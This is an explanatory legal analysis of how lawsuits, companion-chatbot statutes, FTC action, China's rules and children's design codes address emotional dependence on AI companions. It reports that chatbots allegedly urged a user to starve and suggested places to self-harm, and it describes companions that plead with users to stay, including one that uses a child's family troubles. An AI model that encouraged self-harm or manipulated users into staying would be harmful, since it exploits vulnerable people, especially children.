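Oregon followed on November 17. Announcing the suit, the state's justice department said that ChatGPT's human-like design hooks children into what Duncan called "emotional dependence that can harm already vulnerable children." Outside the United States, British Columbia had brought a similar case against OpenAI in September.

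Kentucky's suit, filed in January 2026, is the one aimed at the operator of a dedicated companion app. In October the state revealed passages it had previously redacted. According to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026), the state alleges that one chatbot called a user worried about their weight "a whale" and advised them to starve for a week or two, and that another suggested new places to cut to a user considering self-harm. These replies are cruel but don't encourage attachment, so they support claims about acute harm more than claims about dependence.

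The passages also include a user's March 2025 email to the company's help center reporting an aggressive chatbot. Complaints like this can show what a company knew while it was still promising safety. Kentucky does not give the users' ages, though it alleges that some were children. Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior after the company added safeguards. But those safeguards are voluntary, and 40 attorneys general have warned in the company's bankruptcy that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

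In May 2026, an Iowa court let the state's consumer fraud suit against Roblox, a similar case, go forward, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Newsroom*. Roblox is a game platform, so the ruling does not settle how Iowa's courts will treat text that a company's own model generates.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm and enforce age limits. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers. The FTC used its section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

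The agency does not seem to have published any findings or brought a case as a result. That is not unusual, as its study of social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. The answers may help the FTC choose cases, but a study cannot by itself make a company change its product.

Advocacy groups had already asked the agency to act. In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode filed a complaint about Replika. They alleged that its maker advertised unproven health benefits, designed its companions to build emotional dependence, and encouraged users to upgrade at intimate moments. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained that characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms posed as licensed therapists and promised confidentiality. The June complaint fits the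 deception test very well because a claim to hold a license is either true or false. The Replika complaint deals more directly with dependence, but only its allegations about health claims and sales tactics fit easily within established law.

Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but the agency has no duty to respond. It has announced no action against Replika's maker over these allegations, though it usually keeps investigations confidential.

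The FTC has weaker remedies than many states. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or statute. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting refunds for consumers quickly. The agency can still obtain an order to stop a practice and seek fines if the company disobeys.

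### Where consumer law falls short

A company that promised little may not have deceived anyone. If an app advertises a jealous girlfriend who hates it when you leave, a customer whose chatbot pleads with him every night has received what was advertised. Vague slogans are also hard to challenge, because courts treat statements such as "safety is core to our mission" as too general for anyone to rely on. A company can therefore reduce its exposure under deception law by saying less about safety. Omitting an important risk can also be deceptive, but usually only if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading.

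A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise, but it must involve substantial injury. The FTC's 1980 policy statement says that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair." Financial loss and risks to health or safety usually can, and a small loss to many people can be substantial in total. A state challenging dependence therefore has a stronger case if it can show that users paid for unwanted subscriptions or became ill. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. An operator whose companion pleads with people not to cancel their subscriptions might face a similar claim. The injury is much harder to identify if the companion is free and only pleads with users not to log off.

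The state must also show that users could not reasonably avoid the injury. An operator will answer that an adult can delete the app. Expert evidence about compulsive use could help the state respond, but the trials have shown attachment rather than loss of control. The last condition, that the benefits do not outweigh the injury, is easier to meet in a narrow case. A court could easily conclude that guilt-inducing farewells have little value, but a case against warmth in general would be much weaker because many users value a chatbot's support.

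Enforcement also depends on who holds office. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected partly on constitutional grounds. He became chairman four days later. No public case followed, although he later launched the September inquiry. In December 2025 the FTC canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation.

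Forty-three states elect their attorneys general, many of whom seek higher office. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns the rival chatbot Grok, was helping to fund his campaign. Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action against Grok, which had drawn criticism for letting users make sexual deepfakes. An attorney general's political ambitions and donors may affect which companies a state pursues and when it settles, though they don't make the allegations against OpenAI false.

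Concern about chatbots crosses party lines. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on October 14 are Republicans, while Democrats hold the office in Oregon, New York and California. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand stronger safeguards (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025). The letter raised emotional dependence and cited at least six deaths allegedly involving chatbots (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). It has no legal force, but companies that received it will find it harder to claim that nobody warned them about dependence.

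## What do the laws written for companion chatbots require?

States have started to regulate companion chatbots directly as well as through consumer protection law, imposing duties that apply regardless of what a company advertised. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The main laws passed so far require little for adults beyond notices and suicide protocols, and they limit manipulative design only for children.

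### California's SB 243

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), excludes bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. OpenAI would struggle to claim this exclusion for ChatGPT, since many people also confide in it.

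An operator must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. It may not let people use its chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish this protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line.

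If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual suggestions. During "continuing" interactions, it must remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

Someone who used Character.AI for its reported average of 80 minutes a day would never see the three-hour reminder. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* adds that the act does not explain when an interaction stops "continuing." If leaving for a few minutes resets the clock, a teenager who takes short breaks could talk for six hours a day without seeing a reminder.

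From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they follow. The office will publish the data. These reports may show how often users are in crisis, but they won't cover how long people use a companion chatbot or how many try to quit.

A person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. "Injury in fact" is the minimum harm that entitles someone to sue, and it is usually less than the serious emotional distress that a negligence claim requires, so lost sleep might be enough. Few lawyers would take a case worth $1,000 if the law didn't also provide for attorney's fees.

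The act also states that its duties add to those under other laws. An operator therefore can't argue that detailed regulation leaves no room for a negligence claim, as the Indiana casino successfully argued about gambling rules.

### What 180 days without a reminder could cost

Suppose a 15-year-old gives a companion app his real age, then talks to it for a little over three hours without a pause on each of 180 days in 2026. The app never reminds him to take a break. The minimum award is $1,000 if a court treats the missing feature as a single violation, or $180,000 if it counts each day. If he had talked for six hours a day, the app would have failed to give two reminders each day, and counting them separately would double the minimum to $360,000. He could recover more only by proving his actual losses were higher.

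The wording favors the larger figures, since a duty to act "at least every three hours" suggests a new breach each time the operator fails to act. The operator would answer that it made one mistake, leaving out a feature. It could also cite *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), in which the California Supreme Court found a $17,300 penalty unconstitutionally excessive for a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities. The penalty had accumulated under a statute that set it at $100 a day.

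The teenager must also show that the lack of reminders injured him. That is difficult if he would have dismissed them and kept chatting. His best evidence might be any app records showing that he or similar users logged off sooner after the company added reminders.

No suits or rulings under SB 243 seem to have been reported yet, so nobody knows how courts will count violations. The act is less than a year old, and the early suits against OpenAI concern events in 2025, before the act took effect. Character.AI had also ended open-ended chat for minors by then.

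The claim in this example will not cover conduct after 2026, because California has repealed the special duties toward known minors, effective January 1, 2027. Most of the replacement duties begin on July 1, according to *Adam's Law*, an analysis by Eichen and Leong (2026) for the law firm ZwillGen. This appears to leave minors in California without a required break reminder for six months. The teenager could still sue over conduct in 2026, but the operator might argue that the repeal also ended claims that had not reached a final judgment. California courts have sometimes applied that rule to rights that exist only by statute.

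### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no company can promise that a language model is incapable of producing a harmful sentence.

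Bauer-Kahan and Senator Steve Padilla returned in 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on September 10. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing, supports the law. The new law requires "reasonable measures" against a list of specific behaviors, rather than a chatbot that cannot cause harm.

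Operators must determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. An operator that excludes minors has few other duties under the law. Operators that admit minors must, by default, turn off push notifications and the chatbot's use of earlier conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Unlike the limit in Meta's settlement with the states, these time limits cover conversations with the chatbot.

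The law's text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also lists things the chatbot should not do with a child, including discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, flattering excessively and "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support." The last item comes close to a direct ban on fostering dependence.

The list fits the experimental evidence on warmth and manipulative farewells fairly well, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives less support to the memory setting.

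The right to sue is narrower than under SB 243. A child must have suffered actual harm, and there is no minimum award. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000, which is more than eight years of Character.AI's $9.99 monthly subscription. The law makes it much easier to show that the operator owed a duty and broke it, but a claim by a teenager who is dependent but otherwise well may still fail for lack of a recognized injury.

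Public prosecutors have more power because they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, without proving that anyone suffered serious distress.

Operators must also assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, including the risk of severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child." This standard could exclude harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer, which is nearly the opposite of the eggshell skull rule. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps.

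### New York and the other states

New York's first companion law, which took effect in November 2025, protects adults as well as children. It requires operators to have a crisis protocol and to notify users that the companion is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about a user's feelings, and any suggestion that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user. The chatbot also may not use personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier.

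This law covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, except single-purpose tools such as customer service bots. It bans the twelve features unless the operator has confirmed that the user is an adult. An adult who refuses an age check would therefore get the children's version.

The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the law's definitions are overbroad and would effectively ban minors from useful tools. The criticism has some merit, because the law also bans outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions," which could stop a chatbot from telling a student which of two opening paragraphs it prefers. The attorney general can issue regulations that may clarify the law's scope.

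| Law and start date | Who is covered | Main requirements | Does it ban manipulative engagement techniques? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Users of chatbots able to sustain a relationship; extra rules for known minors until the end of 2026 | Notice if users could be misled, suicide protocol, three-hour reminders for minors | No | Injured users: actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
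| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law), mostly July 2027 | Minors using those chatbots | Age checks, time limits, parental controls, risk assessments | **Yes, for minors** | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm |
| New York companion law, November 2025 | All users of AI companions | Crisis protocol, notice at the start and every three hours | No | Attorney general |
| New York S. 9051-B, January 2027 | Minors, and users whose age the operator has not established | Ban on twelve features | **Yes, for the same users** | Attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation |
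| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | Users of chatbots that behave like companions; extra rules for likely minors | Notice if users could be misled, suicide protocol, three-hour reminders for minors, annual public reports | **Yes, for minors** | Injured users: actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | Users of chatbots able to sustain a relationship; extra rules for minors | Notices every three hours, hourly for minors; protocol covering self-harm and eating disorders | **Yes, for minors** | Attorney general and injured users, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
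| Utah HB 452, 2025 | Users of mental health chatbots | Notice that the chatbot is AI, limits on advertising and on sharing chat logs | No | Attorney general |

Washington's list of banned techniques resembles California's new one. It covers excessive praise, imitation of romantic relationships, discouraging breaks, promoting isolation from family and prompting users to return for emotional support. Oregon mainly targets rewards that prolong use. It also bars chatbot outputs that "simulate emotional dependence" with minors, a phrase the law does not define. The phrase seems to describe a chatbot that claims to need the user, so the ban may not cover one that makes the user dependent without such claims.

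A dependent user who sues in Washington may recover little, because the state's Consumer Protection Act compensates only injuries to "business or property." The Washington Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that this phrase excludes personal injuries. A teenager's family might recover subscription fees but nothing for distress or lost friendships.

Other states have mostly chosen notices and crisis protocols. Connecticut's SB 5 and Georgia's SB 540 require a notice every three hours, or every hour for minors, according to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By August the tracker listed chatbot laws in 15 states, including some that cover only mental health chatbots. Utah's broader companion bill, HB 438, died in the state Senate in March, as JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports. Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves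 as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Companies are trying to influence these definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google has helped write chatbot safety bills while seeking exemptions, and that tech companies want wording that leaves out some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose chatbots would exclude the products that most people use for emotional support from these laws.

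The bans on flattery and emotional appeals are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the time limits. The California, Washington and New York laws have clauses meant to keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one part, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that Oregon's law has no such clause.

### The GUARD Act and attempts to override state laws

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make chatbots state regularly that they are not human. It has not become law, and it was not among the three federal bills in Gluck and Fryc's August table of chatbot legislation advancing through Congress.

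One of those three, the KIDS Act, has passed the House. It is part of a children's online safety effort whose future in the Senate is unclear (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators have called the House measures "toothless," and a Senate committee has advanced four bills of its own (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act. Curtis said parents should be confident that AI tools are not "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence" (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

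Congress could also override the state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and states have continued to pass AI laws.

The same order directed officials to draft a proposal for a federal override that would exempt state laws on child safety. If Congress adopted such a proposal, Adam's Law would probably remain in force, but New York's requirement to give adults notices might be overridden.

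### China's rules on emotional interaction

China has gone further by regulating emotional dependence in adults too. On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on July 15. Under Article 2, the rules cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer sustained emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, sets out the article in full.

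The measures include special protections for minors and older people, as well as duties to prevent addiction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Article 10 imposes design requirements on providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026).

The draft that the government published in December 2025 would have required providers to be able to protect users' mental health, guide them on emotional boundaries and warn of dependence. It would have prohibited providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would have had to assess how dependent users were, intervene in cases of addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also have barred them from obstructing users who wanted to leave a companion. Most American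 laws do not cover these problems when the user is an adult.

Measuring dependence intrudes on users' privacy, because a provider must analyze their most private conversations to do it. Article 1 of the measures lists national security and the public interest among their purposes, along with the rights of individuals. A rule that requires companies to monitor users' emotions is more worrying in a country where the state can easily obtain the results.

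In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize the final measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They propose adding the user's mental state as another criterion. Otherwise, a severely depressed 34-year-old might not receive the special protections for vulnerable users.

### Would these laws help someone who is dependent?

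SB 243 gives almost nothing to the 34-year-old Californian who talks to a companion for six hours a day. He already knows that the companion is software, and its operator may not have to disclose this, since a reasonable person might not be misled. The suicide protocol doesn't apply because he is not suicidal. In New York he would see two or three notices a day that the companion is artificial, which would tell him nothing new.

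Notices that a chatbot is not a person do help some users. A child may believe a character that claims to be human, and a user who is starting to lose touch with reality may benefit from regular correction. Any notice can also interrupt a long session. But a dependent user rarely needs the correction, and a person with no one else to talk to may find an hourly reminder painful.

A more useful notice would tell users how long they had talked that day and how that compared with a limit they had set themselves. It would address their behavior, whereas the other kind of notice only describes the nature of the chatbot. Nobody has tested whether either kind reduces dependence.

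Starting in July 2027, Adam's Law would stop a 15-year-old from using a companion chatbot after two hours unless a parent allowed more. The operator would also have to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from pleading with the user to stay or encouraging the user to rely on it for comfort. These protections would end when the user turned 18, even if the user was still attached to the chatbot.

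Time limits have weaknesses as well. California's two-hour limit applies to all the companion chatbots one operator controls, so a teenager could use up his time on one app and move to a competitor's. The limit also applies equally to someone practicing Spanish and someone in the middle of a breakup.

### Should adults be free to choose a companion?

Many people object to extending such rules to adults. Adults may choose relationships that others consider bad for them, and the law rarely intervenes. Many users also seem to benefit, at least through brief relief from loneliness. A housebound woman who spends her evenings with a chatbot may have reasonably decided that it is better than being alone. If a legislature limits her to two hours, she loses some of that company and gets nothing to replace it.

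*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the early California and New York laws with China's draft. It finds that American law leaves users to decide what kind of relationship they want and to bear the consequences, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to protect them more broadly. The newer American laws for minors have moved closer to the Chinese position, but adults are still largely responsible for themselves.

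Supporters of regulation can reply that some rules protect an adult's choice from the company. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells kept some users talking, but most of those sampled still wanted to leave. A rule requiring the chatbot to let them go restricts only the operator. The same argument supports a ban on false claims that the chatbot loves the user, because a choice based on a lie is less free. This argument is weaker for users who enjoy the pretense without being deceived.

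Another reply is that a person's wishes can conflict. The man may want to talk until 4 a.m. tonight and also want to be someone who gets enough sleep. The law could require operators to let users set a daily limit in advance that they cannot lift until the next morning, much as problem gamblers can ask casinos to exclude them. Neither California law requires this for adults. Such a rule would be hard to call paternalistic, since each user would decide whether to have a limit and how strict to make it.

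Legislators could also make the less manipulative version the default and let adults opt out, so that someone who wants a jealous, dramatic chatbot girlfriend could have one. But operators might reduce the opt-out to a box that everyone ticks on the first day, before they know how attached they will become. Asking again after a few months would help, though a dependent user would probably tick the box again.

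None of these replies justifies a ban on warm companions or a compulsory two-hour limit for every adult. No trial has shown that warmth harms the average user's health, so a general ban would deprive many people of something they value to protect a minority that nobody can yet identify reliably. The replies also do little to help a man who has lost his friends, says he is happy with his companion and does not want to stop. His family may be right that he is worse off, but overriding his decision by law would require much better evidence than anyone has now.

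## Do children's design codes and addictive feed laws cover companion chatbots?

Companion chatbots may also come under laws written for games, websites and social media. Design codes require companies to design online services in children's interests if children are likely to use them. These codes cover most companion chatbots but mainly govern how operators handle personal data. Addictive feed laws restrict the personalized feeds that social media companies show to minors, and they probably do not cover one-to-one conversations with a chatbot.

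### The UK Children's Code

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote the first of these codes under the Data Protection Act 2018. Companies have had to follow it since September 2021. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) sets out 15 standards for using the data of anyone under 18. The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has used a child's data fairly, though the code is not a separate law. The maximum fine for a serious breach of data protection law is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

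The code applies to online services that children are more likely than not to use, even if the company did not intend them for children. General-purpose chatbots probably qualify. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that children use chatbots more than adults do and that both groups turn to them for companionship. The code exempts online counselling services but not general wellbeing apps, so advertising a companion as good for users' mood would not by itself exempt it. An operator can stay outside the code by keeping children out, as the ICO recommends for services unsuitable for them.

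### A companion that uses what a child has told it

Suppose a 14-year-old in Leeds tells her companion chatbot that her parents are separating. When she says that night that she has to sleep, it replies that she shouldn't be alone with everything happening at home, and she stays for another hour.

The code requires the operator to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration when designing the product. Internal records showing that the operator considered only how long children stayed would be good evidence of a breach. But the standard is very general, and the operator could say that it designed the companion to comfort children in distress.

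The standard on detrimental use of data comes much closer to a rule against fostering dependence. The ICO's *Detrimental use of data* warns that "data-driven features which make it difficult for children to disengage" are likely to breach the legal requirement to use data fairly. It also says companies should use neutral wording when offering the option to continue, without suggesting that a child will lose out by leaving. The companion's reply goes against that advice, and uses what she told it in confidence to do so.

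The ICO bases this warning on precaution rather than proof of harm. It cites advice from the UK's Chief Medical Officers, who called for more research on screen use and recommended that companies remove "addictive capabilities" in the meantime. This makes the ICO's task easier than an injured user's in court, because the ICO may not have to show that the companion made this girl dependent. However, the advice was about screens in general, so an operator could argue that it does not cover chatbots.

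The warning also applies only if the operator uses personal data. If the companion had answered only "Please don't go," the operator could say that it had used none. The ICO might reply that the model had to process her messages to produce any answer, so every plea uses personal data. This reading is reasonable, but no reported decision seems to have adopted it, and the ICO acknowledges that it "does not regulate content."

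The standard on nudge techniques, which are design features that steer users toward the choice the designer prefers, prohibits only nudges to hand over unnecessary data or weaken privacy protections. The ICO's *Nudge techniques* adds that companies should not exploit "human affirmation needs" for these purposes. *Age appropriate design*, the ICO's 2019 consultation draft, proposed to ban nudges that lead children to extend their use of a service, but the ICO dropped those words from the final standard. A companion that tells a child it feels closer to her when she shares secrets might therefore break the standard, but one that begs her to stay might not. The operator would argue that the secrets are necessary data because the product is meant for confiding.

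Finally, settings must give children a high level of privacy by default. In its audit guidance, *Detrimental use of children's information*, the ICO tells companies to let a child choose whether to activate optional personalization. If long-term memory is optional, the operator should leave it off until the child turns it on. That would have prevented a companion from bringing up her parents weeks later, but not on the same evening, when what she had said was still in the conversation. Leaving memory off may also do little about attachment, since Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to it.

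### Enforcement in Britain

The ICO does not seem to have punished any company for making a child dependent on a chatbot. In its best-known chatbot case, it issued a preliminary notice in October 2023 alleging that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot to children. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap revised its assessment.

The ICO considers compulsive use part of its remit. In its 2026 submission to the government, *Information Commissioner's response to 'Growing up in the online world'*, it says it is looking at excessive or compulsive use in its work on social media recommendations. But that work is slow. In March 2025 the ICO ordered TikTok to provide information about its recommendation system. TikTok appealed, and need not provide it until the appeal ends. The ICO's 2023 fine against TikTok is also still before the courts. The ICO has asked the government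 to shorten the appeals process.

5Rights' *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues that the code can already deal with AI that encourages emotional dependence if the ICO enforces all 15 standards. The children's rights group points out that the ICO has not confirmed any service as fully compliant. The group's criticism of piecemeal enforcement is fair, but stricter enforcement would not settle whether the code covers a chatbot's pleas when they don't draw on what a child has confided.

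Parliament has strengthened the law behind the code. Since February 2026, companies have had to take account of children's need for extra protection when they design their systems, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* (2026), a guide for businesses. The ICO has not yet revised the code. Mondaq reports that the ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI that will cover children's data. That code would be an obvious place to settle how the rules apply to companion chatbots.

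### California's code and NetChoice v. Bonta

California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022, following the British model. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect and has kept much of it on hold since. The Ninth Circuit issued the latest appeal ruling, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), on March 12.

The act covers businesses above a certain size whose services children are likely to use. It lists six indicators of likely use by children, and the court read any one of them as enough. They include evidence that many children use the service and design elements known to interest children, such as cartoons and celebrities. A large companion app with anime characters would probably be covered even if its operator had no figures on its users' ages.

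The district court had blocked the whole act, reasoning that a company cannot tell whether its service appeals to children without examining the content. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because a company can often tell from data about its audience. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in general instead of its application to one company. It therefore had to show that the act's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The state had pointed out that the act could also apply to ride-hailing and payment apps, and NetChoice had not addressed those examples.

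The judges kept the blocks on the restrictions most relevant to dependence.

| Part of the California act | Status after the March 2026 ruling | What it could do about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children | No longer blocked | Decides who receives the protections |
| High privacy settings by default | No longer blocked | Might limit how a companion uses a child's data |
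| No use of a child's data in ways that materially harm the child's health or well-being | Blocked as too vague | Might stop a companion from using a child's confidences to prolong a chat |
| No manipulative design ("dark patterns") that leads children to harm themselves or give up privacy | Blocked as too vague | Might cover pleas to stay |
| Assess and reduce risks to children | Blocked since 2023 on free speech grounds | Would have made operators study the risk in advance |

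The state is not necessarily enforcing the provisions that are no longer blocked. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the case has gone back to the district court. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the state agreed to pause enforcement temporarily when NetChoice renewed its challenge after the first appeal, and that the same could happen again. No later ruling seems to have been reported. If the attorney general does enforce the act, penalties run up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Companies no longer have 90 days to fix a violation and avoid a penalty, because the courts have blocked that provision too.

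The court's objection to vagueness matters for chatbots because a company has to be able to tell what a law forbids, and researchers do not agree on when use of a companion becomes harmful to a child. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supports design codes, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could remove the vague wording and keep the substance. That may be possible for the limits on collecting data, but it is harder for a ban on harmful uses, because a legislature would first have to define the harm.

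The court's reasoning also does not guarantee that the act would survive a challenge from a chatbot company. The judges relied on the possibility that the act covers many businesses that publish nothing. A company whose whole product is conversation could argue in its own case that the act burdens its speech.

### Vermont and Nebraska

Vermont's 2025 Age-Appropriate Design Code Act imposes a duty of care on companies that handle minors' data. A company's design and use of data must not result in reasonably foreseeable emotional distress or "compulsive use," which the act defines as repeated use that materially disrupts a major activity of a minor's life, such as sleeping, eating, learning or communicating. A teenager who talks to a companion until 3 a.m. every night and falls asleep in class would fit the definition well. Compulsive use is close to what researchers mean by emotional dependence,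 and a state could prove it without a diagnosis.

However, the act provides that the content of the media a minor views cannot establish distress or compulsive use. Legislators probably included this exclusion to protect the law from a free speech challenge. The exclusion works well for infinite scroll, but an operator would argue that a chatbot's replies are content, so the state cannot use them to prove its case. The state would have to rely on features such as constant availability, memory and unprompted notifications, or persuade a judge that a trained tendency to plead with users is part of the design.

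The Vermont act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court stops it. NetChoice sued in federal court on November 24, 2026. It objects that the rules require "proportionate age assurance" without clearly defining it, and offer no safe harbor to a company that picks one method over another (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). In mid-November, just after the state revised its rules, an industry group was still asking for more time to comply (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Urges More Time for Businesses to Comply*).

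EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* predicts that the challenge to Vermont's act will fail because the act regulates data and design, not content. The record does not support that much confidence. The act avoids the terms that the Ninth Circuit found vague in California's law, but courts in Vermont's circuit do not have to follow that ruling, and the act's duty to prevent distress is not obviously more precise than those terms.

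Nebraska's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act took effect in January 2026 and relies more on settings. It requires companies to give minors tools to limit their time and to control features that encourage longer or more frequent use, such as notifications and rewards. A companion's pleas might count as such a feature, but a dependent teenager would have to want to turn them off. There appears to be no lawsuit against the act. In June, a federal judge partly blocked a separate Nebraska law on parental consent for social media, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

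### Why a conversation is not a feed

New York and California passed addictive feed laws in 2024. New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before showing minors an addictive feed or sending them notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. California's SB 976 imposes similar limits.

The two laws define an addictive feed in nearly the same words. It is a service, or part of one, that recommends, selects or prioritizes "multiple pieces of media generated or shared by users" for someone based on information about that person or their device. Instagram's main feed is a clear example.

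A companion's conversation meets only part of this definition. The replies are personalized, and a judge might accept that a series of messages is multiple pieces of media. But the model generates the messages, so they do not come from other users and are not selected from existing posts. Legislators were worried about a different design, an algorithm that picks the next video from millions.

User-created characters complicate this slightly. An operator that wants Section 230 protection may argue that a character's creator is responsible for what it says. That argument would help the state apply a feed law, because it would make the replies look more like media "generated by users." The state would still have to show that the app was selecting or recommending the replies.

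The laws are more likely to cover the page where a user chooses a companion than the conversation itself. That page resembles a feed if the app uses a teenager's earlier chats to recommend user-made characters. A court could restrict those recommendations without restricting the conversation. Similarly, a company with a chatbot inside its social media app might have to change the feed but not the chat.

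A companion chatbot that messages a 14-year-old at 2 a.m. to say it misses her breaks neither New York's nor California's addictive feed law if the app has no addictive feed. If the app does have one, the message would break California's law, which covers any notification from the service, but not New York's, which covers only notifications about the feed.

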